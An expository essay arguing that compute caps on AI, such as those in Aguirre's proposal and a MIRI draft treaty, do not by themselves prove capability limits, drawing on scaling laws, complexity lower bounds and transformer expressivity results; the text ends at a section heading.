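# Why a limit on AI compute does not by itself prove a limit on AI capability

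## What a compute cap limits and what a capability bound must say

A compute cap is a fixed limit on the amount of calculation that an artificial intelligence system may use. People who want to restrain AI are interested in such caps because calculation is much easier to measure than ability. It also runs on specialised chips that only a few companies can make, whereas software can be sent across borders at almost no cost. They hope that limiting a system's computation will also limit its abilities. This must be true at some level of the cap, since a system that can't perform any operations can't answer questions. That level is hard to identify because it depends on what the best possible program could do with the permitted computation, including programs that nobody has written.

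Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input by multiplication and addition to produce an output. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The amount of computation is measured in FLOP, and its speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. Training finds good weights by running the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve a score. Inference is running the finished network. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight in use. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for a token and 2 × 10^14 for an answer of a thousand tokens. Training takes far more computation,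 but the developer does it only once. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) put it at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for the leading models of the time.

### Two proposals, and what they count

An inference cap has to specify what it applies to. A cap on a single answer is naturally measured in FLOP, and an operator can get around it by splitting a long job into many answers, each starting from the notes in the previous one. A cap on a running system is naturally measured in FLOP/s, and a slow system may still work on one problem for a year. A cap on all the copies together limits their total work, but it gives little information about the best single result, because the operator may use the whole allowance on one question.

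Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, proposes hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any output of a model and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a system of connected networks and other software may run. The total includes training and data preparation. If a small model learned from the outputs of a larger one (a technique called distillation), the total also includes the larger model's training. An appendix to his essay treats the same 10^27 FLOP as a limit on training.

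The figures are consistent with each other. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, so the speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 of them. A system running at 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. The 100-billion-weight model above could produce 500 million tokens a second without breaking the limit. The cap is aimed at runaway superintelligence and does not restrict ordinary use. For enforcement, the essay suggests chips that need fresh permission after a licensed quantity of inference, which suits a limit in FLOP, or chips that refuse to run a model above a set speed, which suits a limit in FLOP/s.

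A stricter proposal leaves inference almost unrestricted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI. It forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also forbids post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). The 10^24 ceiling is a thousandth of Aguirre's total and is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025. Anyone may keep running existing models, and inspectors check that the chips are doing that and not training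 new ones.

The plan depends on stopping before a dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues concede that once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm when it runs, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means.

Neither proposal claims to derive its numbers from a known limit on capability. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, warns that better algorithms could make the limit useless, and would let an international agency lower it. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they add restrictions on research because better algorithms can raise capability without more compute. Both plans may be sensible precautions. A capability bound would be stronger. It is a justified statement that no system within the cap can reach a stated level of capability, and it needs two definitions.

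### The best achievable capability and the minimum compute

Suppose there is an agreed test. Let S(a) be the score of a program a on that test, and let cost(a) be the most compute the program uses on any task in it. Then the best achievable capability under a cap C, and the minimum compute for a level L, are:

B(C) = the largest S(a) among all programs with cost(a) ≤ C

C*(L) = the smallest cost(a) among all programs with S(a) ≥ L

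Both range over every program, known or unknown. If no program reaches L at any price, C*(L) is infinite.

A cap C is a capability bound at level L exactly when C is below C*(L), the least compute with which any program can reach L. Equivalently, B(C) is less than L. If C is below C*(L), no program that reaches L fits under the cap. If C equals or exceeds C*(L), at least one does, and the bound fails. So a regulator who wants to rule out a dangerous level of ability needs a cap that is certain to be below C*(L). The compute used by the most efficient program built so far that reaches L is not a safe cap, because it is always equal to or greater than C*(L).

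A toy case from Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) illustrates the definitions. A machine must act before a deadline and has a list of decision procedures to choose from, each with a known running time and quality. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. Suppose the list contains only three procedures, taken from one of their examples, with quality 0.2 in 2 seconds, 0.5 in 5 seconds and 0.7 in 7 seconds. If time stands in for compute and the deadline is 6 seconds, the best achievable quality is 0.5, and the minimum time for 0.7 is 7 seconds. A 6-second cap is therefore a true capability bound at 0.7, because the list is complete. If someone invents a procedure that reaches 0.7 in 3 seconds, the bound no longer holds, even with the same cap and machine.

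For real computers, the list is every program the machine can hold. Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if its program l maximises V(l, M, E), the expected value of running l on machine M across a set of environments E. This is essentially B(C), with the machine and its clock as the cap. They give the example of tournament chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That memory holds 2^26 bits, so there are 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Most are gibberish, and a few play legal chess. Since the list is finite, at least one program on it has the best expected result against a given set of opponents, though Russell and Subramanian don't identify it.

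B(C) is therefore well defined. A test of 200 questions marked right or wrong has only 201 possible scores, and B(C) is the highest one that any program within the cap attains. We know that B(C) is at most 200, but we lack an upper estimate low enough to be useful.

Unlike length or temperature, capability has no common unit, so the value of B(C) depends on which tasks the agreed test includes and how the examiner weights them. If the test is a fixed list of questions that a developer knows, a program can store the answers and look them up with very little computation. B(C) then reaches full marks at a tiny C, which makes the bound trivial. To prevent this, the test has to draw on more tasks than a program could store answers for, or the cap has to limit memory as well.

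A bare FLOP limit leaves more than memory unspecified. Weights store the results of earlier computation, so a model trained with more compute can reach the same score with less inference. Ruiloba Portilla compares released models on GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, and finds that a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the larger one reached with 111,300. (The post puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, and each token from a smaller model usually takes less compute.) If a model sends a hard calculation to another machine, whether that compute counts toward the limit depends on how the rule defines the system. B(C) therefore depends on several conditions besides C, and no one can check a bound that leaves them unstated.

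### Why success is proof and failure is not

If a model runs within the cap and scores 60 per cent, then B(C) is at least 60 per cent. But if a thousand models run within the cap and none scores above 60 per cent, that does not prove that B(C) is at most 60 per cent, because B(C) is the maximum over all programs that run within the cap and the thousand are only a sample. They also can't be treated as a random sample for estimating how the rest would score, because people with similar training built them in the same few years, mostly by varying one method.

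The same asymmetry holds even for a single model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests set lower bounds on what a model can do but never upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether the tester has drawn out its full ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes this point as already commonplace. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the cases on a benchmark of buffer overflows, a common class of software flaw. Another team then put the same model inside better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The figures don't include the compute used, and the new software may well have made the model do more work per case, so they don't cleanly measure what changes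 at a fixed cap. They do show that the first result was a poor guide to the model's limits. A bound on B(C) would have to account for that uncertainty for every model and also cover models that do not exist.

Lower bounds hold for the test used and perhaps for little else. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists reasons why benchmarks overstate ability, including that developers train toward the kind of task benchmarks contain and that real work is messier. It also lists reasons why benchmarks understate ability: drawing out a model's best performance is expensive, and a broken website or a refusal can stop an agent for reasons unrelated to skill. The reasons for overstatement call for caution in claiming that "B(C) is at least this high" for ability in the world, but they don't help to show that B(C) is low.

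Later chess programs exposed a gap between how well earlier programs played and what their hardware allowed. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that a later program, Stockfish 8, still plays at a rating of about 3,000 when limited to the compute of an ordinary 1997 desktop, and drops to Kasparov's level only at the speed of a 486 processor already on sale in 1994. The experiment let Stockfish keep a gigabyte of memory, which hardly any desktop had in 1997, so it somewhat overstates what those machines could do. Even so, an observer in 1997 who concluded from the existing desktop programs that such a machine could not play at champion level would have been wrong about B(C), and further testing of those programs would not have revealed the mistake. Stockfish's rating is not an upper limit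 either, since a better program could play at a higher rating with the same compute.

### What scaling laws state

It is tempting to fill the gap with a scaling law, since these laws do connect compute to results and have held up well. In a simple form the law is

loss ≈ E + a × T^(−b)

where loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, T is the compute used in training, and researchers fit the constants E, a and b to a series of training runs. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) credits a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues with naming the phenomenon, a power-law fall in loss as models and data sets grow.

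This formula does not include inference compute, so letting a finished model reason for ten times as many tokens does not change T. The constants also apply to only one family of methods. A new architecture or a better selection of data gives a new curve, and the old curve cannot be used to predict how far below it the new one will lie. E is the level toward which this family's fitted curve flattens out, and it is not guaranteed to be a floor for other families.

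Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even with different architectures, if they were trained on the same data. Predicting the score on a particular task is much harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases.

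Curves for inference compute also flatten. Ruiloba Portilla plots the scores of released models against the number of tokens they used and finds a plateau in every half-year release period. But the curves move up from one period to the next, and the number of tokens at which scores peak generally grows. Because later models have moved the plateau, it describes only the models of a given half-year and does not bound B(C).

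Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closest to mapping compute to ability in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and estimated, for each amount of initial training compute, the score that 98 per cent of models do not exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, also the ceiling in the MIRI treaty, the estimate is 83 per cent on a test of following instructions, 54 per cent on hard competition mathematics and 42 per cent on graduate-level science questions. The estimates differ by test, so they do not give a single capability level for models trained with that much compute.

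Zhang and colleagues call their curves capability boundaries, but they draw them so that about one model in fifty lies above, and they say the true boundary could be higher if their data under-represent some kind of model. On four of the six tests, the curve from one period predicted the next period well. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above it at the same training compute. For a regulator with a threshold at 10^24 FLOP, the figures are best read as a rough lower bound on what is already possible under the limit.

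## What complexity theory can prove about the best possible algorithm

Test scores can't establish an upper limit on B(C), so one would have to come from a general argument about all programs. Computational complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much time and memory problems require, has some arguments of this kind, called lower bounds. A compute lower bound is a proof that every algorithm in a stated class needs at least a certain amount of compute for a task. If the class includes every program, and a dangerous system would have to perform the task, then any compute cap below that amount is a capability bound.

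### Sorting by comparison

Suppose a program has to put n different items in order and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The items can arrive in n! orders, where n! is n × (n − 1) × ... × 1, and the program has to treat each order differently to end with a sorted list. A comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons in a row distinguish at most 2^k cases. The program therefore needs enough comparisons to satisfy

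2^k ≥ n!, which gives k ≥ log2(n!) ≈ n log2 n − 1.44n

Five items can arrive in 120 orders. Six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 of them, so any program that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs at least seven comparisons for some orders, and one method never needs more than seven. For a million items, the minimum is about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, takes at most 19 million. Headroom is the factor by which the best possible algorithm could reduce the compute that today's best methods need. For sorting a million items by comparison, it is less than 1.03, because the minimum also applies to programs nobody has written yet.

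The proof assumes that the program gets information about the items only by comparing them. Suppose the items are a million nine-digit account numbers. A method called radix sort places each number into one of 1,000 bins according to its last three digits, gathers up the bins in order, and repeats this for the middle three digits and then the first three. This sorts the list with three million placements and no comparisons. Each placement has a thousand possible results instead of two, so the limit of 2^k cases doesn't apply. A placement and a comparison take different amounts of time, so the two totals don't measure the saving exactly. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, mentions radix sort in *Complexity no Bar to AI* to show what programmers can gain by specialising. The n log n bound applies to a program that must sort any items that have an ordering, whereas most real programs sort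 numbers or text.

### Kolmogorov's conjecture about multiplication

Nobody has found a comparably strong counting argument for multiplying two n-digit numbers. The method taught in schools multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes n² small products. People had multiplied for thousands of years without finding anything substantially faster, and Andrey Kolmogorov, a leading twentieth-century mathematician, conjectured that nothing faster exists. He presented the conjecture at a seminar in Moscow in 1960, and Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student who attended, refuted it within a week.

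His method works like this. To multiply 2314 by 4231, split the numbers into halves: 23 and 14, 42 and 31. The ordinary method needs four products of halves, 23 × 42, 23 × 31, 14 × 42 and 14 × 31. The middle two matter only through their sum, and Karatsuba saw how to get that sum from a single extra product:

23 × 42 = 966

14 × 31 = 434

(23 + 14) × (42 + 31) = 37 × 73 = 2,701

2,701 − 966 − 434 = 1,301

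The answer is 966 × 10,000 + 1,301 × 100 + 434 = 9,790,534.

Karatsuba's method replaces four products with three products and a few additions. The same step can be repeated on each smaller product until only single digits remain. A 1,024-digit number splits in half ten times before reaching single digits, so the school method needs 4^10 digit products, about 1.05 million, while Karatsuba's needs roughly 3^10, about 59,000. In general, the number of digit products in Karatsuba's method grows as n^1.585 for n-digit numbers.

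This is a scale-dependent improvement, a change of method whose efficiency gain grows with the compute used. On two-digit numbers it saves one product in four but requires extra additions, so it may not be worth using. At 1,024 digits it cuts the number of products by a factor of 18, and at a million digits by more than 300. Someone who tested it only on small numbers would have had little reason to think it important.

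In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in about n log n log log n steps, and they conjectured that the minimum is n log n. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n in 2019. Their analysis applies only to numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) binary digits, far more digits than the observable universe has atoms, so practical software still uses older methods. Nobody has proved that n log n is the minimum. Peyman Afshani and colleagues showed in 2019 that circuits for multiplication need about n log n gates if a conjecture about sending data through networks is true. Without such an assumption, the known lower bounds for general methods barely exceed the number of steps needed to read the two numbers.

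Kolmogorov's evidence in 1960 was that many able people had tried for a very long time and failed to find a faster method. The evidence that today's AI methods are close to optimal is of the same kind, but it comes from a few years of work on a much less well-defined task.

### Theorems about every program

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that a longer time limit lets computers solve more problems. In its usual modern form, their time hierarchy theorem compares two limits, f(n) and g(n), on the number of steps a program may take for an input of length n. If f(n) × log f(n) becomes negligible next to g(n) as n grows, some problem can be solved within g(n) steps but not within f(n). For example, some problem can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n². The theorem assumes a standard simplified computer (a Turing machine with several tapes) and a limit g(n) that such a machine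 can time for itself. It concerns the worst case as inputs grow without end.

The proof constructs a problem whose input is the text of a program, padded with extra symbols to make it long enough. The task is to run that program on its own text for up to g(n) steps and then give the opposite of its yes-or-no answer. If a program could do this correctly within f(n) steps, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer when run on its own text, which is impossible. The logarithm in the condition allows for the extra work of running one program inside another.

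This problem has no practical use itself, but mathematicians can use it to prove that more familiar problems are hard. They do this with a reduction, which translates each case of one problem into a case of another, so that a fast method for the second would also solve the first. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein used reductions to study chess on n × n boards, with more pieces as the board grows. They proved that any program that can decide who wins from every position needs time that grows exponentially with n. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it doesn't limit play on the ordinary board, where n is always 8, or programs that play very well without being able to decide every position. The theorem therefore allows for all the improvement in strength from the desktop chess programs of 1997 to Stockfish on the same hardware.

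Some lower bounds have been proved for inputs of a fixed size. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer studied weak monadic second-order logic of one successor, a formal language for statements about whole numbers and sets of them. They proved that a circuit that correctly decides the truth of every statement of up to 610 characters needs at least 10^125 gates. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would not fit in the known universe. A regulator would like a compute bound of this form, because it gives a specific number for inputs of realistic length and covers every possible circuit. But it applies to perfect performance on a task chosen for its difficulty. It doesn't rule out a machine that could decide most of the statements people actually want decided.

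Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no best possible algorithm. For any speed-up, however large, such as reducing t steps to log t, Blum constructs a problem for which every program that solves it can be replaced by one that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. The replacement can itself be replaced by a still faster program, and so on without end. These problems are artificial, like those of the hierarchy theorem, and there is no general procedure for finding the faster program. C*(L) is still well defined for a finite test, because each program uses a whole number of operations on the task that requires the most, and a collection of whole numbers always has a smallest member. But Blum's theorem means that a problem need not have a natural rate of difficulty that researchers could approach and recognise.

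For problems whose answers are easy to check, Leonid Levin described in 1973 a single program that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of program length, and checks their outputs. If the fastest program is 1,000 bits long, Levin's search takes about 2^1000 times as long. Theorists ignore constant factors, so in their sense we already have an optimal algorithm for breaking codes or finding short proofs. But whether a compute cap would prevent these tasks depends on how much compute the fastest program needs, which we don't know.

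### The weakness of circuit lower bounds

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Circuits are useful for studying limits on compute because every computation of fixed size, including one pass through a neural network, corresponds to some circuit. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that nearly all yes-or-no functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. For 1,000 bits, that is about 10^298 gates.

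Shannon's argument doesn't identify any of the hard functions. Theorists have since tried to prove a strong bound for an explicit function, meaning roughly one whose answers an efficient program can compute or at least check. The record in 2022, proved by Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang, was about 3.1n gates for a function of n bits. For 1,000 bits, that is 3,100 gates, and a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about a thousand. The strongest general bound for an input of that size is therefore only a few FLOP, while a large language model uses hundreds of billions for a single token. A useful limit on capability would require a far stronger bound than anyone has proved for an explicit function.

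Much stronger bounds hold for restricted circuits, but like the sorting bound, they can fail when the restriction is removed. In 1985, Alexander Razborov proved such a bound for circuits that contain AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. To decide whether a group of people can all pair off, given a list of acceptable pairs, these circuits need a number of gates that grows faster than any fixed power of the group's size. With NOT gates, circuits of moderate size are enough. Proofs about transformers, the networks behind current language models, also concern a restricted class of computation.

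In 1994 Razborov and Steven Rudich offered an explanation for the lack of progress on unrestricted circuits. In most known proofs, the prover chooses a property of functions, shows that no function with a small circuit has it, and then shows that the target function does. Razborov and Rudich call such a proof natural if a sizeable share of all functions have the property and a program can test for it efficiently, given a function's full table of values. Such a test can help distinguish random functions from those with small circuits, since a random function will often have the property and a function with a small circuit never will. But cryptographers believe that some functions with small circuits look random to every efficient test, and much of modern encryption relies on this. If such functions exist even when the tests are allowed nearly exponential time, no natural proof can establish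 that an explicit function needs large unrestricted circuits.

The barrier therefore depends on an unproven belief about cryptography. It also doesn't rule out proofs that use a property that is rare or hard to test, and it doesn't affect the hierarchy theorem, whose proof works differently. But it does suggest that strong bounds are missing for a deeper reason than lack of effort.

Because unconditional results are scarce, theorists usually prove that a task is hard if some other problem is hard. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning about n^c steps on an input of length n, for some constant c. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP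 differ, so they treat NP-hard problems as intractable.

### A claimed proof that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply reasoning of this kind to intelligence itself. They claim to have proved that producing human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw error-free examples of situations and human responses, and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. A situation s is a string of n bits, the possible behaviours form a set B, and the behaviours a human might show in situation s form a smaller set B_s. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than a given length K, such that

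Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations grow more complex, provided it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d. The engineer needs to succeed only with a probability that stays above a similar threshold. The standard is deliberately low. If four of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 0.39 per cent of the time. With situations of 1,000 bits and a margin of 1/n, a program that succeeds 0.49 per cent of the time would pass. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning.

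Their proof relies on a hardness result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. In the problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives a size limit k and a source of examples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. The solver must decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either an efficient program of size at most k predicts every label, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than a negligible amount. Hirahara's work implies that telling these cases apart is intractable, even though they are so different.

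Suppose some method M performs AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. We give M the labelled strings as if they were situations and human responses, and set K equal to k. We run M many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one. If a perfect program exists, M will sometimes find a program that clearly beats chance, and enough repetition makes it very unlikely that every run fails. If no program beats chance, every run will fail. The best program's score on the fresh examples therefore shows which case holds, so this procedure solves Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time with only a small chance of error. Since that is supposed to be impossible, M can't exist.

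Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI system produced in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They add that building human abilities one at a time would not help, because a tractable way to make and combine the parts would also be a tractable way to make the whole.

Even if the proof were sound, it would not bound B(C), because it concerns the work of finding a program, which belongs to training, and the cap applies to running one. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program with human-like behaviour exists and allow every candidate program to run in polynomial time. If such a program fits under the cap, it counts toward B(C) even if nobody has a way to find it. The theorem could at most support the claim that people will not obtain the best programs by learning from examples of behaviour, which would still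 interest a regulator.

### Guerzhoy's objections

The proof has a gap where it gives M Hirahara's labelled strings in place of human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those strings. The contradiction follows only if M works on every distribution of examples that a program can generate in polynomial time. The appendix to the original paper does require M to learn "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the argument works, but AI-by-Learning becomes the task of learning any efficiently computable pattern from examples. Theorists have known since at least Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning that this is too much to require.

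The paper's main claim is about the distribution of human responses, but its theorem is about the worst distribution in a very large class. Guerzhoy compares basing the claim on this theorem to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its general type are NP-complete, when some puzzles of that type have a special structure that makes them easy. Human responses also have much structure. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities that random pixels lack.

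Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If one replaces human behaviour with ImageNet labels throughout the proof, every step remains as valid as before, and the conclusion is that learning to classify the images is intractable. Yet neural networks have classified them successfully since 2012. Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example. The same substitution would lead to the conclusion that no method can efficiently learn to tell images of below-average brightness from brighter ones (with the boundary at 128 on a scale from 0 to 255), which is easy to learn at any image size. This example avoids two objections that a defender might raise against the first, that ImageNet images have limited size while the theorem concerns growth without limit, and that the ImageNet classifiers fail under stricter tests.

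Repairing the proof would first require a mathematical definition of "human-like". The paper describes the distribution as the behaviours that humans may display, which is not precise enough to use in a reduction. Guerzhoy accepts that one might in principle reduce a known hard problem to a properly defined version. He also expects any repaired proof to have to address inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Averaged over all conceivable problems, no method learns better than another, but convolutional networks learn well from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. A proof about human behaviour would have to show that no obtainable bias suits that behaviour. Guerzhoy says that this is a difficulty for future proofs and not the error in the present one.

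Van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. They could argue in their defence that human behaviour might therefore include examples of arbitrarily hard functions. Guerzhoy anticipates this argument and doubts it, because people have little working memory, and the function may become much easier to learn if the training data include their intermediate notes. If the data leave those notes out, one can make the task impossible by design, for instance by asking the learner to predict messages encrypted with a secret key it never sees, but that would reveal little about learning to behave like a person. He also reports that van Rooij considers it important that the proof admits only distributions that a program can sample in polynomial time. Those distributions still include many patterns of behaviour that no human would produce, such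 as answering every question with the output of a cryptographic scrambling function.

These defences don't close the gap, because neither shows that the human distribution is one of the hard ones. Van Rooij and Guest still hold to their conclusion. In an article on AI in psychology that Radboud University publicised in 2026, they again call AI systems decoys and cite the 2024 paper in support. Guerzhoy's critique appeared the same year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper.

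Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing them is intractable for any physical process, either an exponentially unlikely event took place or P equals NP. This is a fair challenge to the claim that making minds is "intrinsically" intractable. It has less force against the theorem, because evolution didn't learn from recorded examples of human behaviour, and one success at one problem size can't refute a claim about how difficulty grows with size.

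Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable. His objection leaves the question where it was before 2024.

### What hard problems imply for capable systems

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, had earlier used a less formal complexity argument against the idea that an AI could improve itself to godlike intelligence almost overnight. In two blog posts that Branwen quotes at length, Naam points out that computing power per dollar has risen trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the subject is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. He thinks designing minds is probably similar. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as that team. The new mind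 would be about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI that designed it. A reader of Naam's blog plotted several versions of the model, and growth levelled off in nearly every one with non-linear difficulty.

Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself and, with almost no effort, have a design 100 per cent as intelligent as the original. He thinks a more sensible model lies behind the graphs, in which each fixed quantity of computation yields a smaller improvement than the last. But under that model, an AI can keep improving by obtaining more computation, as humanity has done by building data centres. Branwen allows that the assumption of fixed resources might fit an AI permanently confined to one computer.

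An effective compute cap creates roughly that situation, so Branwen's most direct answer to Naam doesn't work here. If returns diminish and the system can't buy more compute, progress will slow, but that still doesn't put a bound on capability. Naam uses chemistry as an analogy for designing minds and has no theorem about designing them, and progress may level off at any point, including one far above human ability.

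Branwen's other replies don't require extra compute. The proofs behind claims of intractability usually concern a program that must find the exact answer to every case of a general problem, including the worst. A useful system often doesn't have to meet that standard. The travelling salesman problem, a standard example of an NP-hard task, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have solved one case with 85,900 cities exactly. For a map of 1,904,711 places around the world, they had by 2007 found a route within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. They know this without knowing the shortest route because they also proved a minimum length for any route on that map. Researchers can sometimes prove a good bound for one case when nobody can prove one for the whole class.

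Planning problems give similar results. Software can translate a planning task into a logical formula and search for values that make it true, and this search is again NP-hard in general. Branwen cites a planner that handled a formula with 1.46 million variables and 141.54 million clauses. Programs that solve such formulas are now routinely used in computer security and proof checking. They succeed because the cases people care about have structure that the worst cases lack.

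Branwen adds that complexity classes leave out constant factors by design. Two systems may both need exponentially more time as problems grow, while one runs a thousand times faster through better code or better use of its chips. That advantage might let it handle only slightly larger problems, but small differences can matter a great deal in competition. At the ratings Branwen gives, the chess program Komodo would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A cap on FLOP counts operations, not seconds, so it removes the advantage of faster chips but not the advantage of needing fewer operations.

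Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that worst-case results are relevant to mathematical discovery, which they treat as the problem of deciding whether any given statement follows from accepted axioms. No algorithm can do this for all statements, and they take the problem's formal classification as at least a rough measure of how hard it is to settle open questions. They considered three machine successes, including a 2024 result that used a language model, and judged that all three came from brute-force search and settled only statements of low logical complexity. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026) refers to more recent advances in proofs that AI systems created or helped to create. Dean and Naibo may still be right that mathematics will never become routine, but by their own account it is hard for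 computers for the same reason that it is hard for people. The undecidability result applies to human mathematicians too, so it can't show that machines must fall short of what humans have achieved, or how far beyond it they could go.

Cryptography is the main exception to this optimism about typical cases, because its designers try to make nearly every case hard. Computational Complexity says that AI and other advances now deliver most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while codes remain unbroken. Codebreaking is also where a compute cap comes closest to having a definite consequence. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Even at one operation per guess, Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^27 FLOP would be enough to try only about three in a trillion of them. This calculation assumes that no method is much better than guessing, which cryptographers believe but can't prove.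 A system may also be able to read a message without breaking the code. Branwen lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used instead, including intercepting computers in the post, exploiting software faults, and stealing keys.

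## Limits proved for transformers with a fixed number of reasoning steps

The transformers behind current language models perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before they produce each token. A task that needs a long sequence of steps may therefore require many tokens, and each one uses up part of a compute cap. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the limits that theorists have proved for such networks.

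### What one pass can compute

A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier positions to each position, and a small network then processes the result at each position. A layer handles all positions at the same time and can use only what the layer below it has computed, so a model with 50 layers carries out at most 50 such steps in sequence. A longer input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers.

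Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a task whose input lists the links of two separate paths in scrambled order, for example "7 leads to 3" and "3 leads to 12", and then gives a starting point. The model must name the last point on the path that contains the start. They prove, assuming a standard conjecture, that for any fixed number of layers there are paths long enough that a transformer answering immediately makes errors at some minimum rate, whatever its weights. Writing a fixed number of tokens first doesn't help. But if the model can write down each point in turn until it reaches the end, a single layer is enough.

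The proof relies on a class of circuits called TC0. The depth of these circuits, the number of gates on the longest route from input to output, stays the same however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input length, and each gate may take any number of inputs. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that TC0 circuits can compute one pass of a transformer if its number of layers is fixed and it stores numbers with about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens.

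*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists counting, sorting, multiplication and division among the tasks in TC0. TC0 appears to exclude some tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before. But nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, and most claims that a transformer can't do something in one pass depend on that conjecture.

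### How a chain of thought extends it

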